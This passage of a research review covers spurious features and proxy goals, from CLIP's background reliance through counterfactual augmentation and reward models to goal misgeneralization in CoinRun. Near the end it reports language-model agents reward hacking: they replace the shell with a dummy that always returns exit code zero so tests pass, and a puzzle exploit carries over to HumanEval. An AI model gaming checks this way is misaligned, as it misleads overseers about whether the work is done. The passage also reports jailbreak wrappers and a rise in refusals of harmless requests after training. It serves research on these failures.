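If web data exposed most proxies, models trained on it should rely on few of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that earlier tests overstated CLIP's robustness because researchers had designed them around the mistakes of ImageNet models. They built a test set, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's mistakes.

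They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled each photograph's background. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

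Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the hard group. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for two network sizes and four training sets. The number in each dataset's name is its approximate size, and the last two datasets went through strict quality filters.

| Network | LAION, 400 million | LAION, 2 billion | DataComp, 1 billion | DFN, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
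| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much data from the same kind of source reduced the drop by less than two points, as expected from pooling if the larger collection has the same bias as the smaller one. Filtering and larger networks helped more, but no network removed the reliance. The largest one trained on the 2-billion-image LAION set still had a drop of 10.6 points.

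Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. In a linear setting with one invariant and one spurious feature, they prove that a model trained with CLIP's objective learns to match captions to backgrounds if the background correlates strongly enough with the object and takes up enough of the image. When they fine-tuned CLIP models on images whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time, using CLIP's objective made the models no more robust than ordinary supervised training did.

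ImageNet models lost less than CLIP models of the same design (10.0 points for ViT-B/16), but the test included only animals that a CLIP model classified less accurately on some backgrounds, which biases it against CLIP. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of it to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. For example, a vulture in a tree may look smaller than one in flight, or be seen from another angle.

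*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested the original CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the same birds are pasted onto different backgrounds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of water birds over water and 70.1% over land. A modified model trained on 12 million images was less sensitive to the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that one CLIP model's accuracy on pacifiers differed by 62 points depending on whether a baby was in the picture. Pacifiers appear with babies in photographs from every country, so the baby is close to a constant proxy for the pacifier. Photographs from more websites would therefore do little to expose it.

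Web training removes some of the shortcuts that models learn from ImageNet, but CLIP has acquired others. *From What to How* (2025) traced CLIP's confident predictions to individual internal components and found over 220 failure cases, including ambiguous words (such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine), written text inside images, and spurious visual correlations. On a test that included 50 of the ImageNet features catalogued by Neuhaus and colleagues, CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. It did significantly worse on ambiguous words and on text in images.

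Like the Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained, CLIP's representation retains more than its predictions use. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) concludes that CLIP has learned both stable features and shortcuts but often classifies by the shortcut. When the task was to tell spiders from crabs, for example, CLIP recognized only about 42% of spiders photographed against a beach. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) removes shortcuts by editing CLIP's weights. A language model rates how strongly each of 4,096 directions in the weights of the last four layers relates to "background" or "location", and the directions with high ratings are set to zero. This method doesn't need environments, but someone has to name the shortcut first.

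### Inferring the missing environment labels

Web data would be more useful if a developer could recover its hidden sources and then apply IRM instead of pooling them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, a three-step method that Li and colleagues later tried on the car images.

1. Train an ordinary model with ERM and keep it fixed as a reference.
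2. Divide the examples into two environments so that the reference model violates IRM's constraint as much as possible.
3. Train a new model with an invariance method, such as IRM, on these two environments.

Suppose the reference model classifies cows and camels entirely by background. Creager and colleagues prove that the most extreme division then puts every photograph whose background matches the animal in one environment and every mismatch in the other. This contrast is sharper than most real environments provide, which explains how EIIL could beat IRM trained with the original environment labels on the coloured digits. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group by 18% relative to ERM.

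The method depends on the reference model making the right mistake. If the reference model uses the animal's shape, step 2 finds environments in which shape is unreliable, and step 3 teaches the new model to avoid shape. In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that no method can escape this problem with pooled data alone. Their example uses two binary features, shape and colour, and two equally large environments that could have produced the data in either of two ways:

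- **Shape is invariant.** It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- **Colour is invariant.** It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

After pooling, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both cases. The two features also err independently of each other, so every combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both cases. For example, both features are right in 63.75% of the examples. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases using only the pooled data, however many examples it has, even though the invariant feature differs between them. With the environment labels, IRM identifies the invariant feature in both.

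Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two versions of the coloured digits. Each test set reversed the spurious feature.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL worked when colour was the proxy and failed when colour was the intended feature, because its reference model relied on colour in both cases. A theorem generalises this example by showing that, for any pooled distribution in which a spurious feature correlates with the label, a different assignment of invariant and spurious features fits the same data.

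The theorem doesn't rule out useful guesses. If proxies are usually easier to learn than the intended feature, EIIL's assumption will often hold. But EIIL tends to expose only the proxy that the reference model currently uses, as in the car experiment. Lin and colleagues prefer to use extra information about each example, such as its date or location. Their method learns to divide the data using only this information, choosing the division that makes the current model's features look least stable. They prove that this identifies the invariant features when the extra information meets certain conditions, and that these conditions are necessary.

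Web data often comes with information of this kind. LAION, for instance, is a list of links, so a developer could group images by website. That would turn implicit environments into labelled ones and remove the need for correlations to cancel, but it would not expose a proxy that behaves the same way on every site. Text is harder because a language model's label is the next word, and what predicts the next word legitimately differs between sources. For example, different words follow "football" on British and American sites. Penalizing every such difference would remove knowledge of both countries along with any proxies.

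### What web data covers

The LAION experiments suggest that diverse training data protects a model mainly against the kinds of variation the data contain. This agrees with the proof that a flexible representation's training environments must roughly cover the environments where it will be used. This protection is often enough to be useful for image classifiers, because a web corpus probably contains many backgrounds, drawing styles and camera types, and developers can add more of whatever is rare.

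Agents are a harder case. An agent may learn to raise the score its training program computes instead of doing the task the score is supposed to measure. To expose this proxy goal, the data must include situations where the score and the task diverge, along with a signal that favours the task. Web text often discusses cheating, and includes some fiction about machines that pursue the wrong goal, but it probably contains few records of an agent's own observations, actions and rewards during training. A description of an agent cheating also differs from a record of one doing it, perhaps more than a photograph of a dog differs from a drawing of one.

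Pretraining on text about goals and rules may still reduce the number of agent trajectories that a developer needs, just as models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings. Those models did need some drawings, however, and the developer would have to supply the trajectories during the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

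## Experiments with counterfactual data augmentation

The fourth reply to the infeasibility argument is counterfactual augmentation, in which a developer adds edited copies of training examples, each with the correct label for the edited version. Researchers have tried it on film reviews, sentence pairs, reward models and chatbots, and the results depended heavily on which attributes they edited.

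### Edits as synthetic environments

An edit can keep the label or reverse it. For example, a developer could paste the cow onto sand and keep the label, or replace the cow with a camel, leave the pasture as it is and change the label to "camel".

Suppose cows average 1 on greenness and camels −1, and the developer makes a label-preserving edit to every photograph, adding a copy with the same animal on the opposite background. The copies form a second environment, in which cows average −1 and camels 1. IRM therefore gives greenness no weight. ERM on the pooled data also gives it no weight, because the two correlations cancel. The developer arranges this cancellation, which would happen in web data only by chance.

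Excluding twelve spurious features generally takes thirteen environments by Theorem 5.1, but with edits it takes one dataset and twelve kinds of edit. If each edited copy reverses all twelve features at once, no weighted sum of them can be a constant proxy. The number of kinds of edit still grows linearly with the number of spurious features, but a program can apply one kind of edit to a million photographs, while adding an environment may mean persuading another hospital to share its records.

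If the developer uses ERM, it matters how often each attribute is changed. Suppose the developer makes twelve copies of each photograph and changes a different attribute in each. An attribute that always matched the label in the originals still matches it in 12 of the 13 versions, so ERM will keep using it. The developer can avoid this by training only on copies in which all twelve attributes take random values, or by using IRM with each kind of copy as a separate environment.

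### Twelve edits against 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the classifier works on a 4,096-dimensional representation and each edited attribute occupies one direction. The twelve edits then vary 12 directions and leave the other 4,084 unchanged. This is harmless if those 4,084 are unrelated to the label, which is the assumption behind the low-rank reply. But suppose cows average 0.02 and camels −0.02 on each of the 4,084 directions, with independent noise of variance 1. Any one of these directions classifies only 50.8% of photographs correctly, so nobody would think to edit it. Their sum classifies about 90% correctly, in both the original photographs and the edited copies.

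Edits that reverse the label can avoid this limit. If the developer turns the cow into a camel and changes nothing else, every spurious feature keeps its value while the label flips. Each spurious feature then has opposite correlations with the label in the originals and the edited copies, and these cancel without anyone having to list the features. Joshi and He prove this for least-squares regression on the Gaussian features of Theorem 5.1 in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). Their result requires the edits to change all the invariant features, but it doesn't depend on the number of spurious dimensions.

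An invariant feature that the developer forgets to edit also keeps its value while the label flips, so the model learns to ignore it along with the pasture. Joshi and He measure the damage as the mean squared difference between a model's output and that of the ideal invariant predictor, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They consider a case in which the averages of the invariant and spurious features each have length 1 and all variances are 1. Let a be the share of the invariant average's squared length that belongs to the edited features. Without augmentation, the difference is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it works out as

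$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

so augmentation does harm when the edits cover less than half of the invariant signal. Joshi and He state a higher threshold of about 77%. On either figure, a narrow set of edits is worse than none.

### Complete sets of transformations

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of a complete set of label-preserving edits without assuming a linear model. An invariance-preserving transformation, as the paper defines it, keeps the information about an input's causal factors intact, such as repainting the background behind a cow. If the training environments together contain every value of the causal factors, and inputs with different label probabilities never look identical, then a model that is optimal on the training data and on every transformed version of it is optimal in every environment.

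In their proof, Vuong and colleagues show that access to all the transformations is equivalent to having sufficient and diverse training environments. The full set of transformations can put any cow on any background in any light, so the transformed data contain every combination of causal and spurious factors, which is how they define such environments. Flexible models therefore still need this coverage, and editing is another way to provide it. In notes to their proofs, they call both conditions impractical, though they mention promising results from using large pretrained models to generate the edits.

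A developer also needs to know which edits are safe. Vuong and colleagues note that changing an image's colours is harmless for many objects but changes the meaning of a traffic light. Cropping can likewise remove the part of an image that determines its label. If an edit alters the causal factor and the developer keeps the old label, training pushes the model to discard information it needs.

### Edits written by people

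The early experiments on text used edits that reversed the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 film reviews and asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of each one while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers also edited either the first or second sentence in pairs from SNLI. The study cost $10,778, including checks of the sentence pairs.

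In sentiment classification, training on edited reviews improved accuracy on new kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, with classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews. With the edits, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews, but it fell by 1.7 points on the original film reviews. Across five kinds of model, augmentation did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons on new kinds of text. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" had large weights in linear models trained on either the originals or the edits alone. Workers changing a review's sentiment had no reason to change the film's genre, so these words stopped predicting the label in the combined data.

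However, BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kaushik and colleagues note that a model could use this to treat the two kinds of review differently. A proxy whose correlations with the label cancel in the pooled data would then remain usable, as it does when a network can tell photographs from drawings. If the proxy agreed with the label in 90% of originals and 10% of edited copies, a model that distinguished them as well as BERT could still get about 72% accuracy from it, provided that its mistakes in doing so were unrelated to the proxy. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that the sentiment models didn't mainly work this way.

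The evidence for sentence pairs is weaker. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 8,300 pairs including edits, and it scored 64.6% on pairs whose first sentence had been edited, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. But that gain was on the same kind of edit that the model had trained on. On ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% after training on the unedited pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) looked for gains on other inference data and, as Joshi and He report, found that the edits didn't improve generalization.

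Joshi and He then tested their explanation that the edits touched too few of the invariant features. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 sentence pairs and an edited version of each, with all the edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on test edits of each type.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Negation changed |
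|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised performance by 4 points on insertions but lowered it by 7 on replaced words and 14 on negation, as the incomplete-edits result predicts. Training on replaced phrases transferred best, which Joshi and He attribute to that category being broad and including many single-word changes.

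Adding more types of edit, with the number of examples held fixed, improved accuracy on MultiNLI, which none of the models had trained on. Adding more examples from the same workers helped less. The edited data beat ordinary SNLI pairs on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. With the full set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% when trained on the edited data and 73.8% when trained on ordinary pairs.

The editing also strengthened an existing proxy. Sentences containing words such as "not" were most often contradictions, and the edits increased this imbalance. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, training on the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data.

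In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that most methods of generating counterfactuals make edits that are too small and simple. They used a language model to rewrite examples more loosely. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and outperformed training on human edits in some settings.

### Reward models trained on edited answers

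More recent work has applied these ideas to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to score higher. If a reward model has learned to prefer long or neatly formatted answers, the chatbot learns that preference too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduced CROME, a method that edits answers without anyone having to name such shortcuts.

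1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that ought to determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of these attributes. The training label prefers the better version.
3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie, because neither answer addresses it.
4. They keep the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original human preferences.

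The rewrites in step 2 resemble the edits that reverse the labels of film reviews. The ties in step 3 penalize a model for preferring the longer of two irrelevant answers. A flexible model might avoid the penalty by ignoring length only when both answers are irrelevant, much as a network could ignore texture only in drawings.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, CROME scored 87.8% using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from questions on safety (77.5% to 87.1%), reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%) and difficult chat (63.6% to 72.3%).

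reWordBench gives better evidence on held-out attributes. It alters questions and answers in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding stray punctuation, irrelevant text, code or comments. CROME hadn't trained on any of these alterations, yet it did better than the baselines on 21 of 23. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the original benchmark to the altered one, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead on the altered version probably comes from being more accurate in general. The researchers had to reconstruct reWordBench from its paper because nobody had released it.

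Srivastava and colleagues also give a bound on the error in an idealized model with k causal attributes, ℓ spurious attributes and m edited examples. Apart from a factor for how well a few causal terms explain the reward, the error is at most of the order

$$\frac1k+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}} .$$

With ten causal attributes, if the number of spurious ones rises from 10 to 4,096, keeping the second term the same takes only about 2.8 times as many edited examples. This is far milder than requiring one environment per spurious dimension. But the theorem assumes perfect edits that change one causal attribute and leave the spurious ones alone. The researchers acknowledge that making an answer clearer may also change its length, and rely on the tie pairs to correct for this.

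### Consistency training

A model that already behaves well on an example can supply the correct label for a label-preserving edit of it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take a prompt that a model handles properly and add a cue that should make no difference, either a user's stated preference for a wrong answer or a wrapper around a harmful request, such as a role-playing scenario. They then train the model to give the edited prompt the response it gave to the original. A variant trains the model's internal activations on the two prompts to match, instead of its responses.

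The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and the last two rows use harmless requests that look harmful.

| Measure | Before training | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer (MMLU) | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Complies with wrapped harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complies with wrapped harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
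| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training reduced flattery more in smaller models. For example, training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to match responses raised the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 62.1% to 74.0%. Compliance with harmful requests dropped sharply, but refusals of harmless ones rose, although those two tests contain only 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in ordinary examples of harmless requests would reduce the refusals.

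These experiments don't isolate a held-out attribute. The flattery test used new questions but the same kind of cue as the training data. The jailbreak tests combined wrappers from training with new ones in a single score, so the improvement on the new wrappers alone could be smaller.

When the researchers trained Gemma 3 to give matching responses to clean and wrapped prompts, flattery fell, but the distance between its activations on the two kinds of prompt grew. So a model's responses can become less sensitive to a cue that its representation still encodes. A developer who only needs outputs that don't depend on certain attributes may not have to erase directions from the representation, although further training could make the model use the cue again.

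Because the model supplies its own labels, the method also preserves any mistakes the model makes on the clean prompts. If a proxy influences the response to a clean prompt, that response becomes the target for the wrapped prompt too. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request.

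### Choosing the edits and trusting the generator

Each method needs somebody to decide what to vary. In consistency training, people choose the clean prompts, the cues and the filters. CROME doesn't require a list of spurious attributes, but it requires a list of the attributes that make an answer good. If that list omits one, such as admitting uncertainty, the edited pairs don't train the reward model to reward it and may train it to reward it less. The sentence-pair experiments showed this kind of loss with human edits. When a developer identifies a shortcut and edits it away, the model may start relying on another, as the networks trained on car images did.

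Leaving the choice to a generator creates a different problem, because the generator's habits can appear in every edit. If Gemini tends to make answers worse by using vaguer wording, then vague wording marks the losing answer in every pair made this way, whatever the subject, and the reward model can learn to penalize it instead of the factual error. More edits from the same generator would repeat the pattern, so vague wording would be a constant proxy. Crowd workers' edits had the same problem, measurably tying negation more closely to contradiction.

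Using several generators would help if their habits differ. Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weaker generator, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. CROME still scored higher than RRM on reWordBench (67.9% against 64.7%) and on 18 of its 23 alterations. But each reward model trained on edits from only one generator, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either had learned from its generator's habits. A direct test would train a reward model on one generator's edits and score it on another's. That test would still miss any habit the two generators shared, as they could if they were trained on much the same web text.

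## Experiments on proxy goals in agents trained across many environments

Training data for classifiers rarely contain more than a few environments, but a program that generates video-game levels can supply a hundred thousand. The premise that developers have too few environments is therefore most likely to be false for agents trained on generated levels.

An environment for a reinforcement-learning agent can be a game level, a task, or the same task with a different reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* splits a training environment into how the world behaves and the objective that determines the reward. A new level changes how the world behaves, but it counts as a new environment in the sense used in the cows and camels example only if it also changes how well the proxy predicts the reward.

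### What a level generator varies

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the platform game with the coin at the right-hand end. A random seed determines each level, so the number of levels is practically unlimited. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) made CoinRun the first of 16 games in a benchmark called Procgen. Procgen's generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear.

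Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. The agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on training levels. In MiniGrid, a simpler family of mazes, 1,000 levels were enough, according to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023).

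These older results measure an agent's competence, not its goal. The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so in CoinRun the coin is at the far right in both. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would therefore score the same. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training levels as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on too few levels memorizes sequences of actions and cannot competently pursue any goal in a new level.

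### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as were needed to close the competence gap, and the agents still generally ran past the coin when it was not where it had been in training. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

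That may not be partial success, because the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand wall. A policy that chose at random among actions that move or jump right collected 55.50% of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points plausibly came from dodging hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The agent missed the coin less often than that policy, so the coin may have had some influence.

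The 100,000 levels didn't help because, although they differed in thousands of ways, moving right was a constant proxy across all of them. In the column-space condition for linear models, each level would only add another row with the same entry for that proxy.

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. An agent that missed 41% of the coins in those levels, as Armstrong's did, would have lost only about 0.8% of the reward available in training. Ordinary training still corrected the failure, without any penalty for differences between environments, because the coin accounts for every reward and moving right accounts for slightly fewer. Ordinary training on the pooled data failed in the coloured digits, where noisy labels made colour the better predictor.

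The variation also didn't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. In a maze experiment, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could be. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that heading for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is only a few squares away from it.

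Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the goal without further rewards. Their method, ACE, recorded images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates. ACE is a company's proprietary algorithm, so outsiders cannot easily check how it produces the candidate rewards. The method also needed levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

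### Which proxy an agent adopts

Training levels that fail to separate a proxy from the goal usually fail to separate several proxies from each other. In the CoinRun agents, the actor, which chooses actions, learned a different proxy from the critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested them in levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, but the actor walked through it and kept going right all 114 times.

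In another maze the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent took the gem 89% of the time, so it generalized by colour more than by shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in similar mazes, where shape usually mattered more. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

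Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Each training maze contained only one object, so an agent trained first on red crosses could keep preferring them without losing reward as it learned to reach black rings. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for it grew and the agent learned less about the second object's other feature, which Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the stages could then produce a noticeably different set of preferences. The theorems about environment counts treat the training environments as a set, so they cannot capture this effect of order.

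Brown and Young also built a small model that simulates how a few preference variables change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. A model like this could help a developer decide which proxy to vary first, though so far it covers only coloured shapes in mazes.

### Selecting levels by regret

Randomizing the coin required someone to notice that its position was the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that doesn't require the developer to know the proxy. It relies on regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets there:

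$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training minimizes the average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training minimizes the largest regret in any level.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000, and a mouse always goes to the corner. Its average regret is at most 0.001, which could easily be too small for training to correct, but its maximum regret could be close to 1. A policy that plays every level optimally has no regret, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including those where a proxy goal would make the agent do the wrong thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this bound holds under any change in the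 mix of levels, as long as the levels come from the same space.

In practice, an algorithm has to search for the high-regret levels:

1. It draws new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer.
2. It trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates the estimates.
3. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the buffered levels and keeps the edited ones that produce high regret.

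Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied proxy goals in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and going to the corner was the proxy. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and going to the dish was the proxy. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and collecting keys was the proxy. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the proxy and the true goal usually call for different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

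Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of the levels to be distinguishing ones in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they computed with a graph algorithm.

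When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, the buffer had none to amplify, because the researchers had chosen edits that could not create them. When they allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralization even though the original generator never produced one. In the linear model, this would correspond to adding the missing row to the matrix.

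Computing exact regret requires solving the level. The practical estimate was the agent's highest return in a level minus its recent average there. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero however badly the mouse plays. In the key task, where the agent rarely got high returns in distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

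Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their replacement estimate did better. PAIRED, an early method, estimated regret as the difference between two agents' rewards and trained a level designer to make this difference large. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this gave the designer an incentive to help one agent succeed, although its levels were supposed to test both fairly.

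The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that developers may misspecify the reward in these unusual cases. An algorithm that seeks out high regret would then train the agent more on the incorrect reward.

### Language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents also want diverse training environments, but usually for a different purpose. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes diversity as broad coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. A collection of environments could cover all four broadly even if one proxy predicted the reward in every task.

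In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, such as a web shop, a search engine or a simulated household, and tested them in all five. Averaged over the five training environments, the smaller model gained about 51 points in the environment it trained in and 3 points in the others, while the larger model gained about 41 and 3. Training on a mixture of environments gave better results overall.

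Like the Procgen scores, these figures measure competence. The environments differ in their commands and in the background knowledge they require, so an agent can fail in a new one without having learned the wrong goal. It could also succeed in all five while pursuing a proxy that earns the reward in each.

Yudelson and Ivanov came closer to testing the goal in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a deliberately varied set of coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. In one family of tasks, they varied how the tests worked so that no single exploit would succeed everywhere. The only thing the tests had in common was that each was a command that had to finish with an exit code of zero. Both models discovered that they could exploit this by replacing a basic program, such as the command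 shell, with a dummy that always returned zero. The exploit had not become the models' main strategy by the end of training, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with a longer run.

The cheating carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where the trained models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of strategies and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive to obtain reward. They suggest that the tasks may not have been diverse enough to produce such a drive. They also consider the opposite explanation for the absence of broader misbehavior, that varied exploits made the models less likely to form a single identity as cheaters. The researchers didn't vary the diversity of the tasks, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Unlike in CoinRun, training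 directly rewarded the unintended behavior.

Behavior learned in a single training environment can also carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to exploit the scoring of a number puzzle did the same on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For one model specialized in code, the exploit rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before training to 41% after. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that received harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles and learned to respond to the style rather than the harm. Mixing the styles across both kinds of prompt would presumably break this correlation, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

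A proxy can also be present before reinforcement learning begins. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave an agent a grid with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The key influenced which path the agent took. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, developers would have to vary proxies that their own training tasks did not create.

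None of these studies varied only the number or diversity of tasks and then measured which goal the agent followed. A language-model counterpart of the CoinRun experiment could train agents on 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks in which a cue always marks the rewarded action, then break the cue in a growing share of the tasks. It could test the agents on tasks where the cue and the instructions disagree.

### Proxies chosen in advance

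In CoinRun and the grid worlds, the researchers knew the proxy in advance. They built a generator that held it constant, then moved the coin or the cheese to see whether the agent followed. The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% therefore measure how often training has to break one known proxy. They don't show how many proxies a richer task contains, or how often agents switch to another proxy after losing the first, as image classifiers did with cars and backgrounds.

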